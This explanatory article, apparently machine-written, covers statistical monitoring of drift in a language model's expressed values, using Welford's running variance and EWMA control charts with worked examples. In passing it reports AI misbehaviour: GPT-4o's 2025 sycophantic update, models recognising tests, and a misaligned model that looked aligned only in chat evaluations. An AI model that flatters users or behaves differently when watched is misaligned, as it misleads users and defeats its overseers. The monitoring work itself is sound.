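# Detecting drift in a model's value profile with running statistics and exponentially weighted averages

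## What a value profile is and what a drift monitor does

When a large language model gives advice to the public, its answers reflect values. If a user asks whether to report a colleague's petty fraud, for example, the reply may put candour, loyalty or the user's own safety first. The model's operators usually want to know whether such tendencies hold steady from week to week, and drift monitoring is a family of statistical methods for checking this. It grew out of factory quality control, where engineers track a measurement, such as the diameter of a part, and try to distinguish a real change in the machine from ordinary variation.

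A drift monitor for a language model can track the model's value profile, which is a list of its scores on several named values over a set of responses. For example, a developer might measure four values on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge, which is a second model or a classifier, scores each of a few hundred responses on every value. The profile is the four averages, which might be 0.82 for honesty, 0.74 for fairness, 0.91 for avoiding harm and 0.68 for respect for the user's autonomy.

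A value profile describes the values that a model's responses express. It does not show what the model "really" values, if that phrase means anything for a model. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach to Anthropic's Claude models. It counts as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer to a subjective question, judging this from the answers and making no claim about the model's inner properties. In 308,210 conversations from one week of February 2025, it found 3,307 distinct values, with helpfulness present in 23.4% of conversations and transparency in 17.4%. The paper acknowledges that conversations alone cannot fully settle what the underlying values are.

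A monitor is still useful despite that limit, because a change in expressed behaviour matters to users whatever its cause. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) defends this kind of measurement as neutral on whether the system has a mind. It also argues for profiles over single rankings, since one model can be more accurate than another but also easier to persuade. The paper is a conceptual proposal, but arithmetic supports this point. If honesty falls by 0.05, fairness rises by 0.05 and the other two scores stay the same, the average of the four does not change.

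### Drift and its lookalikes

Drift here means a lasting change in the distribution of the scores, that is, in how often high, middling and low scores occur. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives the simplest formal version, in which the scores follow one distribution up to some unknown moment and a different one afterwards. The task is to detect the change soon after it happens. This definition is a little broader than what most monitors catch. A model whose honesty scores keep the same average but vary more has also drifted, and a monitor that tracks only the average can miss it.

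Scores can change for many reasons other than drift. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompts produce slightly different answers from day to day, and the honesty average may slip from 0.82 to 0.81 with nothing changed. A single bad answer, such as an invented legal citation, may do real harm to the person who relies on it, but on its own it is not evidence of drift. Xie makes this distinction between lasting "regime changes" and isolated errors. Users may also change what they ask. Huang and colleagues found "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often in relationship advice, so a rush of such requests would raise that value's share even if the model stayed the same. The operator can rule out this cause with a probe set, a fixed list of prompts put to the model repeatedly. Even then, the judge may have changed, since, as *Who Drifted* (2026) points out,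 a silent update to a judge model can alter its scoring with no change to the product.

Real drift can be sudden or gradual, and a check that suits one may barely detect the other. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, runs a separate check for each. For sudden changes, it compares the current run's average score with the average of the past seven days, and a drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning. For gradual decline, it compares the seven-day average with a thirty-day average, and a gap of 1.0 point triggers a warning.

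The slow check catches gradual declines that a comparison with the seven-day average misses. If a score falls by 0.1 points a day for a month, the current run stays only about 0.35 points below the seven-day average, far short of a warning. But the seven-day average ends up about 1.15 points below the thirty-day average, which triggers the slow check. *MOSS* also flags a sudden rise of 2.0 points as suspicious, because an abrupt improvement in a stable system more likely reflects a data fault than a real gain. It seems sensible to treat value scores the same way and check an honesty score that jumps overnight.

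### The quantities and the procedure

Each batch is one round of scored responses, and its average becomes a single point in the series. The mean and standard deviation describe the points recorded while the model is in its accepted state. The mean is their average, and the standard deviation is roughly how far a typical point lies from it. A z-score gives a new result's distance from the mean in standard deviations, calculated by subtracting the mean from the result and dividing by the standard deviation. For the four-value example, a new batch might look like this.

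| Value | Baseline mean | Standard deviation of batches | New batch | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.77 | −2.5 |
| Fairness | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.90 | −1.0 |
| Respect for autonomy | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.70 | +0.5 |

Autonomy moved twice as many points as harm avoidance, but half as far relative to its usual scatter. Only honesty looks unusual, and it may not be unusual enough to justify alerting someone. If batch averages follow a normal distribution, a z-score at least as far from zero as honesty's occurs in about one batch in 80 even when nothing is wrong.

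An alarm raised when nothing has changed is a false alarm. Detection delay is the number of batches between a real change and the alarm. Wider limits reduce false alarms but lengthen the delay, and this tradeoff is unavoidable for a given method and amount of data. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single batch is more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 batches. That is roughly once a year at one batch a day, or once every fifteen days at one batch an hour.

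The operator collects a batch of responses, and the judge scores them on each value. During a warm-up period without alarms, Welford's method updates a running mean and standard deviation for each value, and these become the baseline. After that, an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) blends each new batch average with the earlier ones, so one noisy batch moves the smoothed average only a little, while a run of low batches lowers it further. The program compares the smoothed average with control limits on either side of the baseline mean. When it crosses a limit, the program reports which value moved and in which direction, but it cannot identify the cause. There seems to be no published evaluation of this combination on value scores, so the case for it rests on statistical theory and experience with other kinds of data.

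The statistical methods in a drift monitor are decades old. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced the control chart in 1924, as a plot of a measured quantity with limits around a centre line. The basic chart tests each point separately, so a small lasting shift can stay within the limits for a long time. Roberts described the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart in 1959 and showed by simulation that it detects small shifts. *Note on a Method for Calculating Corrected Sums of Squares and Products* (Welford, 1962) addressed a different problem, the calculation of variance by computer. The usual method lost significant digits, and the more accurate alternative required going through the data twice. Welford's formula uses each value once and doesn't need to store it, so it suits a monitor that runs indefinitely.

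Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, measured the effect of smoothing by comparing an EWMA chart with a Shewhart chart, both tuned to give a false alarm once in 500 observations on average. After a shift of one standard deviation, the EWMA chart took 10.9 observations on average to signal, while the Shewhart chart took 54.6. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart was slightly quicker. These figures hold for independent, normally distributed observations. Scores from live conversations may be neither, since, as Xie stresses, users react to earlier answers and their feedback can shape later ones.

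### Why a live model's profile can move

The most obvious cause of drift is a change to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer who retrains a model to improve its coding or update its facts may change its values without meaning to. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, note that even fine-tuning on benign data can degrade alignment.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay fixed. An operator may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A memory feature may feed notes from earlier conversations into new ones. A search tool may start returning different documents, or a new tool may let the model take actions when before it could only talk. Xie's list of places where drift can start includes the model itself, the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback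 loop and the refusal policy.

Models can also drift during long tasks. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, held to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting, but every model tested drifted to some degree. The study tested adherence to goals rather than values, and its models are now old, but the result suggests that a probe set of short, single questions would miss drift that appears late in a long task.

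Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, seems to do more than any other training stage to set the values a model expresses. In preference optimisation, which usually follows, the model learns from pairs or ratings which responses people prefer. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked both stages in four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They put 550 questions on eleven contested topics to successive versions of each model and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as the average probability of each stance, so their profile covers opinions rather than virtues like honesty.

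Fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, it hardly became more neutral and leaned towards support. Both results match the training data, since Bhatia and colleagues classed 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive.

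They conclude that preference optimisation on two standard datasets then changed little, which is a slight understatement. Under one algorithm, support on climate change rose by 0.27, not far from the 0.38 that they treat as large. Their explanation is more persuasive than that conclusion. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly express the same values and differ in style, so the training has no value signal to pass on. When they built pairs that took opposite sides, one common algorithm, direct preference optimisation, shifted the support stance on immigration by 0.53, while another, proximal policy optimisation, left it unchanged.

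Google DeepMind's interpretability team later found something similar at a much larger scale. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. The team cautions against extending the finding to other model families. The result gives anyone running a monitor reason to expect the value profile to move during a new round of supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages can also move it, as OpenAI found in the spring of 2025.

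### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation fairly well, because training on preferences can move a trait when the preferences favour it, and people tend to like agreement.

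Before release, the new model generally did well in offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive evaluation and trial results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. None of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The user trial was poorly suited to detect it, because the trial used thumbs-up ratings as one measure of success, and training on such ratings had helped make the model sycophantic.

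Early usage and user feedback over the weekend made it clear by Sunday 27 April that something had gone wrong. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, which shows how quickly an operator can shift a value profile without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company has also seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

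A drift monitor would have helped only if its list of values had included sycophancy, or some value that falls as sycophancy rises. A profile of honesty, fairness, harm avoidance and autonomy might have registered the change through honesty, depending on how the judge treated warm but hollow praise. Lucas and Saccucci give an average delay of 10.9 observations for a one-standard-deviation shift. At one batch a day, that is about eleven days, while OpenAI's staff needed about two. A larger shift would have shown up sooner, and hourly batches would have cut the eleven days to about eleven hours.

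## Turning responses into value scores

To turn responses into scores, the operator has to choose the values, write a scoring rule for each, pick a judge, assemble the prompts and decide how many responses make up a batch. These choices determine how noisy the series will be. They also have to stay fixed, because changing any of them can shift the scores as much as a change in the model would.

### Values, scoring rules and the judge

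The GPT-4o update showed what can go wrong when a value is left off the list. An experiment also supports keeping the scores separate. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) built a set of test questions to detect changes in a model's tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, two shifted clearly while the overall score did not move. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two, a sensible check because the largest shifts in a small trial are usually partly due to chance. The self-interest score fell by about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and by 12 with the new questions.

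A scoring rule defines which responses the judge should score high, middling or low. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and asks whether to put their savings into it. For honesty, the rule might give 1 to a reply that plainly names the plan's main weakness, 0.5 to one that mentions it in passing among compliments, and 0 to one that calls the plan sound. The rule should also let the judge mark a value as not applicable, such as fairness when a user asks to convert ounces to grams. If the judge must score every value, the average will include meaningless scores.

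Kaplan kept a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer was the good one. A drift monitor can also use questions whose best answer is disputed, because its scale has to be stable but not necessarily correct. For example, an operator who does not know how far a model should defer to a patient's wishes can still measure whether it defers less than it did last month.

Probes that the model nearly always handles perfectly can miss small declines in quality. When Kaplan had a judge rate replies from 1 to 7, 97% of the reference model's replies scored 7, so a reply could get somewhat worse and still score 7. Harder probes leave more room for change but give noisier scores. Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, could reliably detect a drift of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the good answer 95% of the time. In models that gave it 63% to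 85% of the time, the drift had to be about 6.5 to 11 points to be reliably detected.

The prompts should put the model in a situation rather than ask it to describe its values. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, 2025) found that the values elicited by probing a model correlate only weakly with the actions it prefers. Asking a model how much it cares about honesty is therefore a poor substitute for asking it about the business plan.

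The operator also has to hold the settings constant, including the answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) studied value preferences across response lengths and called for more robust methods to keep those preferences consistent, which is reason enough to hold the length constant.

Another setting, the reasoning mode, can hide drift almost completely. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators sometimes shorten or disable this step to save time and money. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the harmful version scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest questions, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, it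 scored 30.4 points lower. In another experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide roughly four-fifths of the drift.

Kaplan induced this drift deliberately, and nobody knows whether the effect is as large in bigger models. Still, an operator should probe the model in the mode users get, with reasoning on or off, and keep a separate series for each mode if the product uses both. An occasional batch with reasoning off seems worth the small effort even if users never see that mode.

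The judge needs a fixed version and a fixed prompt. Kaplan's judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and it contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so extra questions would improve precision much more than a better judge would. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but a constant error largely cancels when the operator compares this week's scores with last month's. As Kaplan notes, the comparison would still miss changes that the judge cannot detect.

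Replacing the judge mid-series is riskier. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate replies from 0 to 3 without telling it which experimental condition each reply came from. In a check across judges, the scores had a correlation of 0.75, but agreement beyond chance was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So two judges may rank replies similarly and still give them different scores. An operator that stores every reply can later tell whether the judge or the model changed.

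In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recommend recording the model's identifier and the time of each run, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. In their trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could equally explain the failure.

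### Probe sets and live traffic

The operator can score the model's answers to a fixed set of probe questions, or score a sample of its conversations with real users. The probe set keeps the questions constant but misses questions from real users that its writers didn't anticipate.

Models can also often tell that a probe is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always did best, so the problem is probably growing.

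Li and colleagues measured only whether a model can recognize a test when asked, and a model that can may not behave any differently during one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also treats these as separate questions. Kaplan looked for an effect on the drift results and found none. Two judges gave the probes an average of 6 out of 7 for looking like tests, but the more test-like self-interest questions drifted as much as the others. This is mild reassurance at best, because most of the questions looked like tests and there was little contrast between them.

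A constant effect does little harm to a drift monitor. If a model is always slightly more honest when it suspects a test, the baseline includes that extra honesty and a later drop still shows. The danger is that a model gets worse with users while its test answers stay the same. Kaplan describes a similar case from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat evaluations, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

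A fixed probe set can also become less reliable over time. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin favour newly generated test items, warning that developers come to optimise for influential tests, directly or indirectly. But replacing the probes would break the comparison with the baseline, so it makes more sense to keep them private and run a second, changing set alongside them as a check.

Sampled live traffic avoids both the artificial questions and the staleness, but its mix of topics changes. Suppose the model's answers average 0.70 for honesty on medical questions and 0.81 on everything else. If medical questions make up 10% of traffic, the overall average is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.81 = 0.799. If a flu season raises their share to 30%, the average becomes 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.81 = 0.777. The average honesty score falls by 0.022 even though the model answers every kind of question as it did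 before.

A changing mix of topics can also hide drift. If the medical share later fell from 30% back to 10% while the model became 0.02 less honest on every topic, the average would rise from 0.777 to 0.779. A monitor that tracked only this average would show a slight improvement.

The usual remedy is to average each topic separately and combine the averages with fixed weights. With weights of 10% and 90%, the score stays at 0.799 through the flu season, and the later decline shows up in full. This works only if the topics capture the relevant changes in the questions. If patients start asking harder medical questions, the medical average can fall without any change in the model. Averages for small topics are also noisy. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average of 20 medical answers has a standard error of about 0.056, so the operator would need a large fall or many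 batches to notice a problem in medicine alone.

Replaying real conversations combines some advantages of both sources, because a fixed collection of them would keep the questions constant and look more like real use. Li and colleagues describe a technique, proposed by Williams and colleagues in 2025, that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the model under test write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that the style of whichever model wrote the original conversation affected how test-like it seemed, even when the model under test rewrote the last nine messages.

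Ding and colleagues asked models unrelated questions in the middle of long coding sessions. They put each question to a copy of the session, which they then discarded, so the original work was not disturbed. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. In 17 of 23 models, real sessions lowered the score for sounding like the usual assistant by at least 0.30 on the 0-to-3 scale. After a long session, for example, a model that normally disclaims preferences might name Python as its favourite language. The study measured manner more than values, but its method would suit long tasks, where Arike and colleagues found that agents can drift from their goals.

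An operator with both a probe set and live traffic should probably base alarms on the probe set and use the live traffic, averaged by topic, to look for problems the probes miss.

### How much scores vary when nothing has changed

Small models are often inconsistent about values even when the question stays the same. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) put each question ten times to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one set of questions, taken from a psychological questionnaire, the model read 40 short portraits of people and rated how similar it was to each on a six-point scale. In the other, it chose a value and an action in 1,613 scenarios where two values conflict, such as whether to talk to a son about his gaming or forbid it. Du and colleagues counted the questions on which a model changed its answer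 at least once. They then repeated the test with free-text answers and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, classify the stance of each.

| Model | Portraits: rating changed | Scenarios: action changed | Portraits: same stance in all ten free texts | Scenarios: same stance in all ten free texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% | 51.2% |
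| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% | 41.8% |

The results depend heavily on the answer format. Mistral-7B never changed a rating, but in free text it kept the same stance on only 10% of the portraits. Some of this instability comes from the limits of small models, which sometimes repeated the question without taking a position. An operator whose users read free text should still measure noise in free text, because multiple-choice answers can make a model look far steadier than it is.

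These percentages overstate the problem for a monitor, because a single odd answer in ten counts as a change. A model that picks the same one of two actions 93% of the time will change its answer at least once in ten tries about half the time. If the judge scores the two actions 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.25, and the average over 200 such questions has a standard error below 0.02. So a monitor can tolerate a good deal of inconsistency in single answers if each batch is large enough.

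Averaging doesn't help when the wording of a question changes. Mistral-7B answered the portraits with perfect consistency in their original wording, but after minor changes to the prompts it gave its usual answer only 20.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second, and when Du and colleagues reversed the order, it chose the same action as before in only 44.6% of scenarios. An operator who rewords a probe, even to correct a typing error, should therefore treat it as a new probe with a new baseline.

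Setting the temperature to zero should make a model choose the most likely word every time, but in practice it reduces variation without eliminating it. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated identical prompts 20 or 30 times with GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's service, and Llama 3.1 8B, on a local machine. The prompts included requests for summaries, gardening advice and haiku. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama, or about seven and three different answers in 30 runs. At a temperature of 0.7, it was almost 99% for both. On a scale where 1 means that two answers use exactly the same words, the average overlap in vocabulary fell from 0.89 at temperature zero to 0.52 at 0.7 for GPT-4o mini, and from 0.97 to 0.47 for Llama.

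Nicholson's single-author preprint measured the wording of replies, and two differently worded replies can be equally honest, so its figures don't show how much an honesty score will vary. They do imply that a different reply to yesterday's prompt is normal and should never trigger an alarm by itself. They also suggest that an operator gains little by probing at temperature zero if users get replies generated at 0.7, because some noise remains and the probes no longer reflect what users see.

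Kaplan comes closest to directly measuring the noise in a batch average. Every model answered 180 self-interest probes twice with nothing changed, and the two averages typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Scores for an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points across server instances. These server differences were marginal, and they were no longer distinguishable from chance once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

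*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) provides stronger evidence that whole batches can move together. Tschisgale and Wulff gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months, from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.260 and no upward or downward trend. But regular cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and together produced a peak-to-trough swing of 0.139.

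Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may use less computation at busy times, but they could not observe this directly. Their data contained no clear 24-hour cycle, and they infer a daily rhythm from shorter and longer cycles, such as one of 21 hours. They also tested only one physics problem, and value scores may behave differently. Still, an operator who runs every baseline batch at night and every later batch at noon risks mistaking the effects of server load for drift. Spreading the batches over the day, at the same hours every day, is an easy precaution.

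### A monitor with four batches a day

In this example, an operator runs four batches a day, each with the same 200 probes. The judge scores every response from 0 to 1 on honesty, fairness, avoiding harm and respect for autonomy, so a day produces 800 responses and 3,200 scores. Scores for different values may rise and fall together because they come from the same responses. The baseline mean for honesty is 0.80. The figures here and below are invented, though the studies above suggest that noise of this size is realistic.

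When the model answers one probe many times, its honesty scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for the noise in an average score. The formula adds the variance between questions to the average variance of repeated answers to the same question, and divides the total by the number of questions. The variance between questions arises because a different selection of questions would be harder or easier. The operator uses the same probes in every batch, so this variance does not affect comparisons between batches. The remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the prediction variance.

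The sampling error of a batch average is therefore 0.25 / √200 = 0.0177. Live traffic would be noisier. If average scores varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, a fresh sample of 200 questions would have a sampling error of √((0.25² + 0.20²) / 200) = 0.0226.

Batches also differ for reasons that affect many answers at once, such as a busy server. If these shared disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.00935 and are independent of the sampling error, the variances add:

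0.0177² + 0.00935² = 0.000313 + 0.000087 = 0.0004

The honesty series has a variance of 0.0004, so its standard deviation is 0.02. In practice, the operator would start with the observed spread of 0.02 between batches, calculate the sampling error from repeated answers, and subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance to find the shared part.

Using more probes reduces the sampling error, because random errors in separate answers partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce error shared by every answer in a batch. If a busy server lowers the score of every answer by 0.01, the average falls by 0.01 whether the batch contains 200 answers or 20,000.

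| Probes per batch | Sampling error | Variation between batches | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0354 | 0.0094 | 0.0366 |
| 200 | 0.0177 | 0.0094 | 0.0200 |
| 800 | 0.0088 | 0.0094 | 0.0129 |
| 3,200 | 0.0044 | 0.0094 | 0.0103 |

Increasing the number of probes from 50 to 200 cuts the total by almost half, while increasing it from 800 to 3,200 cuts the total by only a fifth and requires 2,400 more responses per batch. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also reports that more questions and repeats do not remove the effects of fixed choices such as the temperature or scoring method.

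Once a batch has a few hundred probes, the operator gains more by spending money on more batches than on more probes, since a disturbance that lasts an hour will not affect the batch six hours later. If disturbances last for days, neighbouring batches share them and the extra batches help much less. Averaging would not remove the effect of the flu season, which lowered every batch score in live traffic by 0.022, slightly more than one standard deviation of this series.

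## Building the baseline with Welford's method

The example above used a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for the honesty series. In practice, an operator has to estimate these figures from the warm-up batches. Welford's method does this by storing three numbers for each value: the count of batches so far (n), the mean of their scores (m), and the sum of the scores' squared deviations from that mean (S). A monitor for four values stores twelve numbers.

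### The recurrences

When the nth batch arrives, with average xₙ, the program adds 1 to the count and updates the other two numbers:

mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁) / n

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁)(xₙ − mₙ)

Both start at zero. The sample variance is Sₙ / (n − 1), and the standard deviation is its square root.

The formula for updating the mean is a rearrangement of the ordinary average. The first n − 1 scores add up to (n − 1)mₙ₋₁, so the new total is nmₙ = (n − 1)mₙ₋₁ + xₙ = nmₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁). Dividing by n gives mₙ = mₙ₋₁ + (xₙ − mₙ₋₁)/n.

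The variance update multiplies the new score's deviation from the old mean by its deviation from the new mean, instead of squaring either one. A new score changes S in two ways. It adds its own squared deviation, and it moves the mean, which changes the deviation of every earlier score. Let d = xₙ − mₙ₋₁. The mean moves by d/n, which adds (n − 1)(d/n)² to the sum of the earlier scores' squared deviations. (There is no cross term, because the earlier scores' deviations from the old mean sum to zero.) The new score lies d(n − 1)/n from the new mean, so it adds (d(n − 1)/n)². The two contributions total d²(n − 1)/n, which is the old deviation, d, times the new one, d(n − 1)/n.

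Welford wrote the added term as d²(n − 1)/n. Later writers often use the product of two deviations instead, as Mastelini and de Carvalho do in *Using dynamical quantization to perform split attempts in online tree regressors* (2020). Welford also gave a matching formula for products of two variables, which a monitor can use for the covariances between values.

Here are the updates for five honesty scores.

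| Batch | Score | Deviation from old mean | New mean | Deviation from new mean | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.0400 | 0.8200 | 0.0200 | 0.00080 | 0.00080 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.0400 | 0.8067 | −0.0267 | 0.00107 | 0.00187 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.0133 | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.00013 | 0.00200 |
| 5 | 0.76 | −0.0500 | 0.8000 | −0.0400 | 0.00200 | 0.00400 |

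The final mean is 0.80 and the sum of squares is 0.004. The sample variance is 0.004 / 4 = 0.001, so the standard deviation is 0.0316. The second batch shows why the method multiplies the deviation from the old mean by the deviation from the new mean. The product gives the true sum of squares for 0.80 and 0.84, which is 0.0008. Squaring the old deviation would give 0.0016, and squaring the new one would give 0.0004.

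The divisor is n − 1 because the scores lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by n would give too small a variance on average. Some software divides by n anyway, including the version of Welford's method in Cohorte AI's *Metrics & Baselines*, the documentation for a program that monitors AI agents. For the five scores, dividing by n would give a standard deviation of 0.0283 instead of 0.0316. After 30 observations the gap is under 2%, which hardly matters.

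### What rounding does to the shortcut

Textbooks often give a shorter formula for the variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which also needs only one pass through the data. For the five scores, the mean of the squares is 0.6408 and the square of the mean is 0.64, so the formula gives 0.0008, the correct variance with divisor n. But a calculator that kept only three significant digits would compute 0.641 − 0.640 = 0.001, an error of 25%. With two digits it would compute 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. These errors occur because most of the digits the calculator keeps are the same in both numbers and cancel in the subtraction.

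Computers keep more digits but can fail in the same way. The blog post *computing variance* adds ten billion to each of the numbers 1 to 5. Their variance is still 2.5, but the shortcut gives 16,384. The sum of the squares is about 5 × 10²⁰, and at that size, numbers in double precision, the usual computer format, are 65,536 apart. The true sum of squared deviations is only 10, so it is lost in rounding. The result can even be negative, which *Algorithms for Computing the Sample Variance* (Chan, Golub and LeVeque, 1983) calls "a blessing in disguise" because it at least alerts the programmer.

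Chan and colleagues show that the danger depends on κ, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. With N observations and a machine's relative rounding error of u, the relative error can grow to roughly Nκ²u for the shortcut and roughly Nκu for Welford's method. For the honesty series, κ is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, so after 100 batches in double precision the shortcut's error would be at most about one part in 50 billion. An operator who used the shortcut on value scores would probably never notice any harm.

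In single precision, which is common in machine-learning software, the same error bounds rise to about 1% for the shortcut and 0.02% for Welford's method. *Updating Formulae and a Pairwise Algorithm for Computing Sample Variances* (Chan, Golub and LeVeque, 1979) reports an experiment on 1,024 random numbers with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, close to the figures for harm avoidance in the first table of baseline values. In single precision, the shortcut's error was about as large as the variance, while an updating method closely related to Welford's had an error of about 0.03%.

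Welford's method isn't the most accurate available. Li (2024), in *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation*, added large constants to data with a variance of 1 and found that Welford's method lost accuracy earlier than a method that merges groups of observations. Value scores never come near such conditions. The operator could instead use the shortcut after subtracting a rough guess at the mean, such as 0.8, from every score, which removes nearly all of the shortcut's loss of accuracy. Welford's method is still a sensible default because it takes no extra effort and needs no guess.

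### Merging and removing observations

An operator may want to combine statistics from two servers, or from two parts of the warm-up. Chan and colleagues gave the general formula in 1979. For groups A and B, with δ = m_B − m_A and n = n_A + n_B:

m = m_A + δ × n_B / n

S = S_A + S_B + δ² × n_A × n_B / n

The first two scores in the table form group A, with a mean of 0.82 and a sum of squares of 0.0008. The last three form group B, with a mean of 0.7867 and a sum of squares of 0.00187. The gap δ is −0.0333, so the last term is 0.00111 × 6 / 5 = 0.00133. The merged mean is 0.80 and the merged sum of squares is 0.0008 + 0.00187 + 0.00133 = 0.004, as before. If group B contains a single score, the formula reduces to Welford's update.

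When many groups are merged, the order affects the rounding error. *Power Transform Revisited* (2025) recommends merging the groups in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, because this accumulates less error than adding one group after another.

The operator can also run the update backwards to remove an old score x, as Wadinger and Kvasnica (2023), in *Real-Time Outlier Detection with Dynamic Process Limits*, do to keep statistics for the last seven days of a battery's temperature:

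m′ = m − (x − m) / (n − 1)

S′ = S − (x − m′)(x − m)

Removing 0.80 from the five scores leaves the mean and S unchanged because 0.80 is the mean. Then removing 0.84 lowers the mean to 0.7867 and S to 0.00187, which are the figures for group B. Mastelini and de Carvalho extend the subtraction to whole groups, so an operator who kept separate statistics for each day could remove a day when the judge had malfunctioned.

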